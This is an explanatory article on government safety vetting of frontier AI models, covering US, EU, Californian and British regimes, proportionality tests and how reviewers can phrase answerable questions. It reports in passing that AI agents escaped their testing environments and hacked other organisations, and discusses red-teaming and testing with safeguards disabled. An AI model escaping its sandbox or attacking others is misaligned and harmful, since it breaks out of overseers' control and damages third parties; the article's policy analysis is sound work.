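# AI Safety Vetting: What to Ask Developers and How to Keep the Review Proportionate

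## What safety vetting is and who does it now

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time, so which models qualify changes as AI improves. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, whereas earlier AI programs mostly did a single job. Some laws define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by capability alone.

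Safety vetting is a review of such a model's safety by a public authority, or by someone acting for one, before or around its release. The reviewer asks the developer what the model can do, how it could contribute to serious harm and what the developer has done to prevent that, and then checks the answers. Serious harm includes help with a biological weapon, attacks on computer networks, or a model acting outside the control of the people who run it. Limited versions of this loss of control have already happened. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken out of their testing environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the victims included Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI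 models.

Developers also test their own models. They run automated sets of questions and carry out red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all built such programmes in-house, and much of the testing stays inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. These tests can be very good, and nobody else knows the model as well as its developer. But the company chooses and marks the tests itself and has a launch date to meet, so vetting adds a reviewer who gains nothing from the launch.

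Vetting also differs from the investigations that courts, prosecutors and regulators carry out after harm has occurred. Vetting reviewers must judge from forecasts how likely a harmful event is, whereas investigators can reconstruct one that has happened. Car safety involves both. The American road-safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and uses it to set standards, without waiting for anyone to die. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) makes this comparison with car safety and adds that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world.

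### Three choices that define a regime

Vetting regimes differ in what the authority can do when a review finds problems. In a review-only regime, the authority examines the model and comments, but it cannot forbid release. In an approval regime, also called licensing, the developer needs the authority's consent to release the model, as is the case for new medicines in most countries. Many arrangements are possible between these two. For example, an authority may have no veto before release but still have the power to order a model off the market afterwards.

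James Lewis, a technology-policy fellow writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues for review alone. He thinks the goal should be "no surprises," meaning that the government learns what is coming, the public gets some transparency, and development continues without limits on performance. He relies on the claim that the risks are still hypothetical and that public discussion exaggerates them. The summer's break-ins have weakened that claim, at least for hacking. He also worries that review will become a slow process that lawyers take over. That concern doesn't depend on the risks being hypothetical, and it is harder to dismiss.

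A regime can also be voluntary or mandatory. A voluntary regime is quick to set up and easy to change, but developers with the most to hide can opt out. A mandatory one has to set and defend a threshold for whom it binds. Lewis wants a mixture, in which companies decide for themselves whether a model needs review but face a penalty if they should have submitted it and didn't. He calls this voluntary, though the penalty seems to make it effectively mandatory. He would also consider a safe harbour, which would give legal protection to developers who submit to review, but he admits that such protection always raises the question of whether it goes too far.

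Government staff can do the reviewing, or the government can license private reviewers. Britain uses the private model for its annual roadworthiness test, which authorised garages carry out under state rules. Government reviewers can see classified intelligence and have no clients to please. Private firms can pay better and hire faster, but a reviewer who depends on the developer for fees and access is in a weak position. The big AI companies already promote the work of outside evaluation firms, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit those firms' access or drop them. A licence would be of little use unless it came with a right of access that the developer could not withdraw. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the US government may also permit AI companies to found a self-regulatory organisation, through which the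 industry would set and police its own standards.

### Proportionality

These choices determine how much power a review has, but not how much reviewers should ask for. The standard for that is proportionality, versions of which courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union use to judge whether a public measure goes too far. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it serves its aim; necessary, meaning that no lighter measure would serve the aim equally well; and balanced, meaning that what it achieves justifies the burdens it imposes.

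Suppose a town wants to stop cars from hitting children outside a school. A lower speed limit on a different street fails the test of suitability because it doesn't protect these children. A limit that applies day and night fails the test of necessity if a limit during school hours would protect them just as well. Closing the road might pass both tests if the town wants to eliminate the risk and no milder measure would do so. But if the road is the only quick way to the hospital, closing it fails the test of balance.

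The same tests apply to every question a reviewer asks a developer. A question is unsuitable if no answer would change what anyone does next. A demand for every training record is unnecessary if a two-page summary would settle the matter. Holding back a useful model for three months to resolve a small doubt about a minor harm is out of balance, even if the doubt is real and resolving it requires three months of testing. The balance test is the hardest because someone has to decide how much weight to give a harm that has not happened.

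### The arrangements in December 2026

The EU has binding law for frontier models and the power to enforce it. California also has binding law, mostly about disclosure, and New York and Illinois have passed statutes too. The American federal government and the British government rely on agreements with developers. None of these arrangements requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

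The central American document is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. One short section covers vetting. Under it, federal agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks, or standardised tests, for how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and may help choose those partners. The 30 days are therefore counted back from the first limited release, which may come well before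 the public one.

Nothing in this section of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Under a later clause, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer unhappy with its review cannot use the order as grounds to sue. In the terms set out above, this is a voluntary, review-only regime with government reviewers.

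The scheme is also narrow. Its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model with alarming skills in biology but mediocre hacking skills would not qualify. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, lists other ways the scheme could miss problems. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too restrictive, or the review may be too short. The briefing also notes that the administration has other ways to put pressure on developers and has required Anthropic to suspend access to one model, which suggests that the government's approach as a whole is less voluntary than the order.

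The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. On 3 August a White House official said that it was ready. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official could not or would not immediately give details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that there was no start date either. Five weeks later the White House had still not released the document, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It is reasonable to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. It is much less clear why the procedure should be secret, because outsiders cannot judge whether the review is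 suitable or necessary without seeing it.

At the end of September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with Trump that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Trump calls it morally binding. The companies promised to set up internal controls that track what their models can do, have internal teams run those controls, work with independent outside auditors, and have an independent committee oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set a target of 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards and for the first meeting of each company's board committee, with auditors due a month earlier, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).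 Because the companies hire the auditors themselves, the arrangement is closer to supervised self-testing than to vetting.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced on 4 October, is in charge of the accord ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. By that count, the period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force has commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and one of its vice chairs is building a system through which companies would warn the government early of breaches and other incidents. The task force discussed no new laws or rules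 at its first meeting.

The government's specialist testers work in the Commerce Department. Their office, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Before the order, its parent institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. In November, the Associated Press reported that the center had only $10 million a year and no permanent head, that it had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope that closeness to the president will bring the center money. Critics fear that it will soften the center's findings, a concern the center can't easily disprove while it isn't publishing its research.

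In the EU, review is a legal duty. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for authorities and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and incidents, models that escape human control, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights.

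The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules, and its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model for evaluation, and order a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), which describes these powers for its clients, says that the office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and that most models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer can release a model in Europe without the office's consent, but it risks losing the market later.

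The office has moved fairly quickly. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of a recall in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Early in November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the summer's incidents. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen explained that the companies had filed reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). In December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that formal proceedings against both companies could open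 that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only the requests for information.

American states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a written policy on how they assess and respond to severe risks), publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act brings similar duties from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has its own statute, SB 315. Neither California nor New York makes developers wait for permission. The federal government has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) observes that none of these is a statute. Congress has yet to settle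 the matter. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and their leading bill would let stricter state laws stand. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that an industry representative at a December debate complained that differing state rules weigh most on small businesses. This complaint is about necessity, since a developer should not have to write three sets of answers if one would satisfy everybody.

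Britain has no law specific to frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body set up in 2023, tests models by agreement with developers, often before release. It cannot block a launch or compel a developer to cooperate. The American center works on formally the same terms but has about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which is roughly $80 million a year, according to Associated Press figures. Lewis, who is no supporter of heavy regulation, thinks the institute could be a model for the United States, or even a partner.

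### Too few questions, or too many

A review that is too narrow can miss serious dangers. The summer's hacks took place during testing, so a reviewer who asked only about models ready for release could have missed them. The American benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so they would not detect a model's biological dangers. A review that finds nothing because the reviewers asked too little may be worse than no review, since people will take it as reassurance.

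A review that asks too much also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. A model that can break into a hospital's network can also find the weakness before a criminal does, and Executive Order 14409 lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those who should get such tools. Each week of review that finds nothing delays their access by a week. There is little agreement on how long a review should last. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that a draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and that Trump put off signing it after industry objected. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days and gives no reason for the number. Nobody can judge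 whether that is too long or too short without first knowing what the reviewer needs to find out.

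## How to turn "is it safe?" into questions that can be answered

A reviewer most wants to know whether the model is safe to release, but asking the developer that directly doesn't help. A developer that is about to launch will say yes, because it would have delayed the launch if it believed otherwise. That answer gives the developer's conclusion without its reasons, so the reviewer has nothing to check.

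The question is also incomplete, so an honest developer could only answer "it depends", which is no more useful than "yes". A pharmacist who hears "is paracetamol safe?" will want to know how many tablets, and whether the patient has liver trouble. A model may be safe on the developer's own servers, where staff can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but dangerous as a free download, because anyone can then remove the safeguards. It may become unsafe when someone connects it to new tools. The answer also depends on how much risk is acceptable, and the developer and the reviewer may disagree about that without noticing.

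### From one question to a tree of claims

Engineers in older dangerous industries faced the same problem, and many now write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British law has required one for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

Safety cases often consist of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "this valve closes within two seconds". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a log of 500 closures. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the 500 closures took place at the temperatures the plant will reach in service. People often leave out the argument because it seems obvious, so mistakes in it can go unnoticed. For example,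 the log may be flawless, but the engineers may have tested the valve cold when it will be hot in service.

Suppose a developer plans to offer a model called Heron, which is good at programming, to any paying customer through the developer's own servers. Criminals might use Heron to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom. The claim at the top of the tree could be "Offering Heron in this way for the next six months will not noticeably increase the number of successful ransom attacks on hospitals." This is much better than "Heron is safe" because it names a harm, a form of release and a period, and events could prove it wrong. It rests on further claims about capability, risk and safeguards.

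The capability branch covers what Heron can do with its safeguards switched off. The developer might claim that Heron can find known flaws in hospital software but cannot complete an attack, from first entry to locked files, without expert guidance. The evidence would be attempted attacks on a replica of a hospital network. The developer would then have to argue that the replica resembles a real hospital's network and that the testers brought out the model's full abilities.

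The risk branch connects that ability to actual harm. Here the developer might claim that criminals with enough skill to guide Heron already have tools that are nearly as good. Records of past attacks and a comparison with models that anyone can download would be evidence for this claim.

The safeguards branch splits again, into three claims. The first is that filters block most requests for help with a break-in. The second is that staff spot the accounts that get past the filters and close them before an attack succeeds. The developer must also claim that nobody can steal the model, because a thief could run it elsewhere without the filters or the staff.

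The reviewer can use the tree to decide where to start. If good tests show that Heron cannot even find known flaws, the rest of the tree hardly matters for this harm, and the reviewer can drop a dozen questions about monitoring. If Heron completes the whole attack unaided, the capability branch no longer supports the claim at the top. That claim then depends almost entirely on the safeguards, so the reviewer should spend most of the available time on them. A different harm, such as help with making a pathogen, needs its own tree, though the claim about theft can be used in both.

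A serious weakness of safety cases is that the author usually wants the conclusion to be true. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. One remedy is to make developers argue against their own case. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires a developer that signs it to justify its decision to release a model and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

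### The parts of a sound question

Each claim in the tree can become a sound question if the reviewer also specifies which decision it serves, what evidence would count, what standard will apply and what follows from each possible answer. If every answer leads to the same next step, the question is unsuitable in the sense of the proportionality test, and the reviewer should drop it.

Consider a yes/no question: "Have you tested the model for cyber risks?" Every developer can truthfully say yes, including one that ran a single quiz on a Friday afternoon. A sound version would be longer:

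> We are deciding whether Heron can go to all customers or only to security firms that you have vetted. You claim that it cannot complete a break-in without expert help. Please send the results of at least 300 independent attempts on the agreed replica network, with the tools Heron had and the time allowed for each. If no attempt succeeded, we will accept the claim and have no further questions about this harm. If any attempt succeeded, we will ask next about your monitoring.

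If a model fails all 300 attempts, there are fairly good grounds to think that its true success rate is below 1 percent, at least on that network. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has only about a 5 percent chance of failing 300 times in a row (0.99 to the power of 300). Thirty failures in a row would leave open a success rate of nearly 10 percent. A reviewer who asks only for "test results" might receive a report based on 30 attempts or 300 and not see the difference.

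Vague questions invite a different kind of useless answer. "How do you ensure that customers use the model responsibly?" will produce several pages about the company's values. The reviewer presumably wants to know whether the monitoring works, and the developer has records from its previous model that bear on this:

> We are deciding whether to recommend a daily limit on Heron's security work for new customers. You claim that your staff close abusive accounts before they do damage. In the past 90 days, how many accounts did you close for attempted break-ins, and how long after the first harmful request did you close each one? If fewer than nine in ten closures took under 24 hours, we will recommend a limit until you reach that rate. Otherwise, we will not recommend one.

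These figures show only how fast the staff closed the accounts they noticed. A careful reviewer would also ask about planted test accounts, which measure how much abuse the staff miss.

The unbounded request for documents ("please provide all documents relating to the safety of the model") looks tougher than the other two and may be the weakest. A large developer could answer it with 40,000 pages. The reviewer can't read them before the deadline, and the page that matters is somewhere among them. The developer can even say afterwards that it disclosed everything. Usually the reviewer has a narrower worry, for example that managers overruled a warning:

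> We are deciding whether we can rely on your internal approval of Heron. You claim that nobody left a serious safety objection unanswered. Please send the paper that the approver relied on and every written objection that safety-testing staff made in the 60 days before the release. If there were none, please say so. We will accept the claim if each objection has a reply that deals with its substance. If any objection lacks such a reply, we will ask to speak to the person who raised it.

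One reasonable objection to questions like these is that a developer who knows the standard will do only enough to meet it. That is a reason to use secret tests, but a poor reason to hide the standard, because a developer who doesn't know the standard can't tell when it has done enough.

The other, stronger objection is that a precise question lets a developer keep quiet about whatever the reviewer failed to think of. Few reviewers before the summer of 2026 would have asked whether a model might leave its test environment and attack another company. A set of precise questions therefore needs at least one open question, such as "what do you know about this model that would worry us, and that we haven't asked about?" The answer is hard to grade, but a developer that leaves out something it knew will struggle to explain the omission later.

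### How two older regulators discipline their questions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale, and in 1997 Congress told it to do so in the "least burdensome" way. The agency's guidance defines this as the minimum information needed to answer a relevant regulatory question, obtained in the most efficient manner and at the right time. The rule governs how much evidence the FDA asks for without changing the safety standard. A company must still run a clinical trial if nothing else can show that its implant works, but the FDA should not ask for one if a bench test would show it equally well.

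The rule also limits the questions reviewers can send. When an application falls short, the FDA sends the company a deficiency letter, and another guidance document, *Developing and Responding to Deficiencies in Accordance with the Least Burdensome Provisions*, explains how to write one. For each deficiency, the reviewer should acknowledge what the company has already submitted, explain why it doesn't settle the issue and how the issue affects the decision, and ask for specific further information, with alternative ways to satisfy the request where possible. The reviewer should also cite the rule, guidance or recognised standard behind the request, or state the particular scientific concern. A supervisor checks the letter before it goes out.

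A reviewer might describe a deficiency in an infusion pump like this. The company's battery test, on page 40, shows eight hours of running time, but the test used new batteries, and hospitals will recharge them every day for years. A pump that stops early could leave a patient without medicine, so the reviewer can't yet conclude that the device is safe. The company should repeat the test on batteries aged by the expected number of charges, or tell hospitals when to replace them. The second option might cost the company almost nothing, and a reviewer who only asked for "more battery data" would probably not have thought of it.

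FDA reviewers also sort deficiencies by seriousness. Major ones would prevent approval if unresolved, while minor ones need a simple fix. A letter may also include suggestions that the company need not answer. The company may reply that an issue is irrelevant to the decision if it explains why.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends requests for additional information when a reactor operator applies for a licence or a change to one. Under LIC-115, the reactor office's internal instruction on these requests, staff may ask only for what they need to reach a decision that is fully informed, technically correct and legally defensible. They may not ask for information that is already in the application or the operator's other correspondence on file, or that they can reasonably infer from what they have. They should cite the relevant regulatory requirement in each request, and should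 not use requests to gather general information or to nudge an operator into promises that the rules don't require.

The NRC also expects its reviewers to draft their safety evaluation before they write any questions. They can then see exactly which sentences lack support and ask about those. Reviewers of AI models could start doing the same immediately, at no cost.

Other parts of the two systems are harder to copy. Both regulators can cite decades of technical standards, but AI reviewers will often find that nobody has written the standard they need. Both also run approval regimes, so an applicant that ignores a question doesn't get approved, whereas a developer in a voluntary scheme such as the American one can withdraw if it dislikes a question. Both sets of rules guard mainly against unnecessary questions and do little to protect the patient or neighbour who is harmed because a reviewer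 left out a necessary one.

### Is the question worth its cost?

Even a well-formed question may not be worth asking. A simple test is whether *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the answer changes the decision for the better, *L* is the loss that the changed decision avoids, and *C* is the cost of answering, including any delay to the release.

If a question about Heron has a 1 percent chance of leading to a change that avoids a $1 billion loss, it is worth $10 million. Answering it takes $200,000 of staff time on both sides and delays the release by five days, at $1 million a day. The total cost is $5.2 million, so the reviewer should ask it. If the delay were ten days, the cost would be $10.2 million and the reviewer should not ask. Nearly all of the cost in this example comes from delay, so the cheapest improvement is to ask earlier, while the developer is still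 working on something else. Questions that the developer can answer at the same time share one delay, which the reviewer should count only once.

The 1 percent is the product of three assumed probabilities: a 5 percent chance that the developer's claim is false, a 40 percent chance that the answer exposes a false claim, and a 50 percent chance that someone then acts on it. The last probability depends on the regime. If the authority can only review, the developer may launch anyway, and if the chance of action drops from 50 percent to 10 percent, the same question is worth only $2 million. An authority that cannot stop a release therefore has reason to ask fewer questions, or to ask those whose answers a developer would find embarrassing to ignore.

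Answers can also mislead. If there is a 2 percent chance that a faulty test result holds back a harmless model at a cost of $100 million, the reviewer should subtract $2 million from the question's value. That leaves $8 million, which still exceeds $5.2 million.

The main problem with this test is that people often don't know the probabilities. Hospitals have suffered many ransom attacks, so an estimate for Heron could draw on some history. There is very little history for a model that escapes its developer's control and does lasting damage. One expert may put *p* at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, which makes the question worth either $10 million or $100,000. The arithmetic can't settle that disagreement, but it can narrow it. With the figures above, the question pays for itself if *p* is greater than 0.52 percent, or about 1 in 190. The experts can then debate whether *p* is above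 or below that threshold, which is easier than agreeing on a number.

Very large losses cause another problem for the test. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of averting it is worth $10 million, so almost any question about catastrophe passes. For such harms, it makes more sense for reviewers to set a time limit and ask the most useful questions first. The test also ignores some benefits of asking. A developer that expects a question will often investigate beforehand and fix any problems it finds, and the answer may help reviewers with the next model.

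The EU code applies the precautionary principle when data is missing. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify ignoring a serious risk. Samwald and colleagues derive from it only a duty to consider current trends in adoption and research when identifying risks, which is a weaker requirement than a presumption against release.

### Three sets of questions in use

The closest thing to a safety case is the Model Report, which developers who sign the EU code must give to the AI Office by the time a model goes on the market. It covers the model's capabilities, the results of the developer's risk analysis, and the safeguards and their limitations. In it, the developer must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, meaning the model after testers have brought out the most it can do. The developer must also explain how it decided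 to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Separate rules govern how far a developer may decide for itself which risks are acceptable.

The report has to include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the office can read what the model did. If a model misbehaves in one output out of 50, five samples will include no misbehavior about nine times out of ten. But the office can ask for more samples, and the developer must then send enough for a proper review.

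The drafters considered the burden on developers. They define "appropriate" measures as those that are suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, which are the first two tests of proportionality, and they want the level of detail to match the risk. Developers keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture on file and submit them only if the office asks. Models that are "similarly safe" to an existing one get lighter treatment. If the office believes that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it submits an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the reasons for releasing the model, which the drafters in effect rank near the top of their questions, and anything about the model that changes the wider picture of risk, such as reasoning that humans find harder to read.

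Some of the remaining questions would probably fail the tests above. For instance, developers must outline how they plan to develop the model over the following six months. The answer is unlikely to change a decision about the current version, but it gives the office time to prepare for the next one.

California's transparency report under SB 53 is much shorter and is written mainly for the public. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a few basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outsiders were involved, and the other steps they took under their safety frameworks. The law doesn't require test samples or the conditions that would overturn the developer's conclusions. The report takes little work to produce, and a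 journalist or a rival can spot a gap, but a summary written for publication will rarely contain enough evidence to check a claim.

The third set is the European Commission's first formal requests for information, from August 2026. The recipients and the text are not public, and accounts of them conflict. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on a 26 August interview with Commissioner Virkkunen, reports that safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models and copyright questions to more than 30 companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the same split. But Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman used the figure of more than 30 for the safety and training-data requests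 together. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) also attributes the combined figure to the Commission.

The combined figure is probably right. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen counts about ten companies in the safety group and about twenty in the copyright group, roughly the spokesman's total. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among those that received requests, and she told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. Mondaq's date of 29 August for the requests can't be right, because Euractiv had reported them three days earlier. The 24 August date from Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, is consistent with Euractiv's report.

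According to Virkkunen, the Commission's safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. She didn't mention any question about what the models can do. That may be sensible, since a Model Report should already cover it, and the NRC would not let its staff ask for information they had on file. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal queries.

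| | EU Model Report | California transparency report | Commission's requests, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Signatories of the code with systemic-risk models | Frontier developers; more from the largest | About ten companies on safety, about twenty on copyright |
| When | By market release, then updates | By release of a new or substantially changed model | By a deadline set in the request |
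| Capability | Description, all relevant test results, samples | Languages, output types, intended uses | Not among the topics Virkkunen described |
| Risk | Estimates with and without safeguards | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Not among the topics Virkkunen described |
| Safeguards | All of them, with their limitations | Use restrictions; steps taken under the framework | Theft protection, outside testing, monitoring after release |
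| Reasons for release | Detailed, with the conditions that would undo them | No separate question | Not among the topics Virkkunen described |
| If the answer is poor | The office can ask for more, test the model or order changes | Civil penalties for missing or false reports | A further request, then possible fines, testing or orders |

The law specifies some parts of a sound question. *Article 91*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the AI Act, reproduces the rule behind the August requests. The Commission may ask for a provider's existing documentation and any additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider,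 so that both sides can discover whether a question is unclear before it becomes binding.

In its request, the Commission does not have to explain, as an FDA deficiency letter does, why the information it already has falls short or what standard it will apply to the answer. A company asked about outside evaluators could therefore describe its arrangements in full and still not know whether they are good enough. In this case the Commission did more than the article requires. Virkkunen told TVN24 that it had sent guidance with the requests on how to carry out an external evaluation, so the companies had something to measure themselves against on that subject, at least.

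## Questions about what the model can do and tends to do

None of the safety topics Virkkunen described concerned what the models can do, though most safety claims depend on it. A model's capabilities are what it can do when people try hard to get it to perform, and its propensities are what it tends to do when nobody is steering it. A model that can break into a network but does so only on request is dangerous mainly when criminals use it. If it sometimes does so unprompted, it is dangerous no matter who uses it.

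The ten questions below cover what the model can do and what it tends to do. They are short so that a reviewer can adapt them by adding the decision at stake and the standard for the answer, as in the questions about Heron, the invented programming model in the previous section.

### A checklist, and how developers scored on it

For biology and chemistry, a reviewer can start from the 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for how developers report tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The standard covers only benchmarks, not red-teaming or trials with human volunteers. Its criteria fall into six groups: what threat the test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model performed, what they compared that performance with, and how the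 developer interpreted the results. Some criteria are alternatives (a test with human graders needs no description of an automatic grader), so at most 23 normally apply to a single test.

A developer that considers a detail too dangerous to publish can show it to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and publish that body's confirmation instead. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a poor test.

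In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, which all three had helped to write, to three model reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 reached 11 of 23 at best, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 5 of 19. At least one of the three reports fully met 8 of the criteria, another 8 were met only partly, and no report met the other 7.

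None of the three reports gave a sample test question, a full account of elicitation, or the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time, so the average report was probably worse. Three reports are a small sample, and reporting may have improved since then, but a reviewer should still expect to have to press for these items, which appear in questions 1, 3 and 7 below.

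### What the developer tested

> 1. Which harmful abilities did you test for, which did you leave out, and why?

When a developer's report doesn't mention a danger, often nobody has looked for it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their models, so a developer may not know what it has left out.

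A good answer for Heron might be that the developer tested it for hacking, for help with pathogens and for copying itself to other machines. The developer did not test for help with chemical weapons, because Heron did worse than the previous model on every chemistry exam, but it will run that test before connecting Heron to laboratory equipment. The answer should also include a sample question from each test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing one, and as Reed and colleagues point out, readers couldn't tell whether the set tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Developers can black out the name of a pathogen and still show what kind of skill a question tests.

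An evasive answer is "we tested extensively across all major risk areas", which doesn't name a single area.

> 2. Exactly which version did you test, and which safeguards did you switch off?

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so the version they tested may be weaker than the one they sell. In April 2026, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not finish a simulated attack on an industrial control system. A month later, a newer version of the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A reviewer who knew only the model's name might have relied on the April result.

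Safeguards matter because a low score can mean that the model couldn't do the task or that it refused. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if developers report only the results with safeguards on, the model will look less dangerous than it may prove to be once somebody gets around them. AISI therefore runs its hacking tests with developers' filters disabled, and OpenAI says this is to measure underlying capability. For a test in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR, a Californian research group that evaluates AI models, both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one.

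A good answer gives the name and date of the version tested, reports results with and without safeguards, and lists any changes made between the test and the release. A reviewer who is told only that "we tested the production system under realistic conditions" can't separate what the model can do from what the filter blocks.

### How hard the testers tried

> 3. What did you do to bring out the most the model can do, and was it still improving when you stopped?

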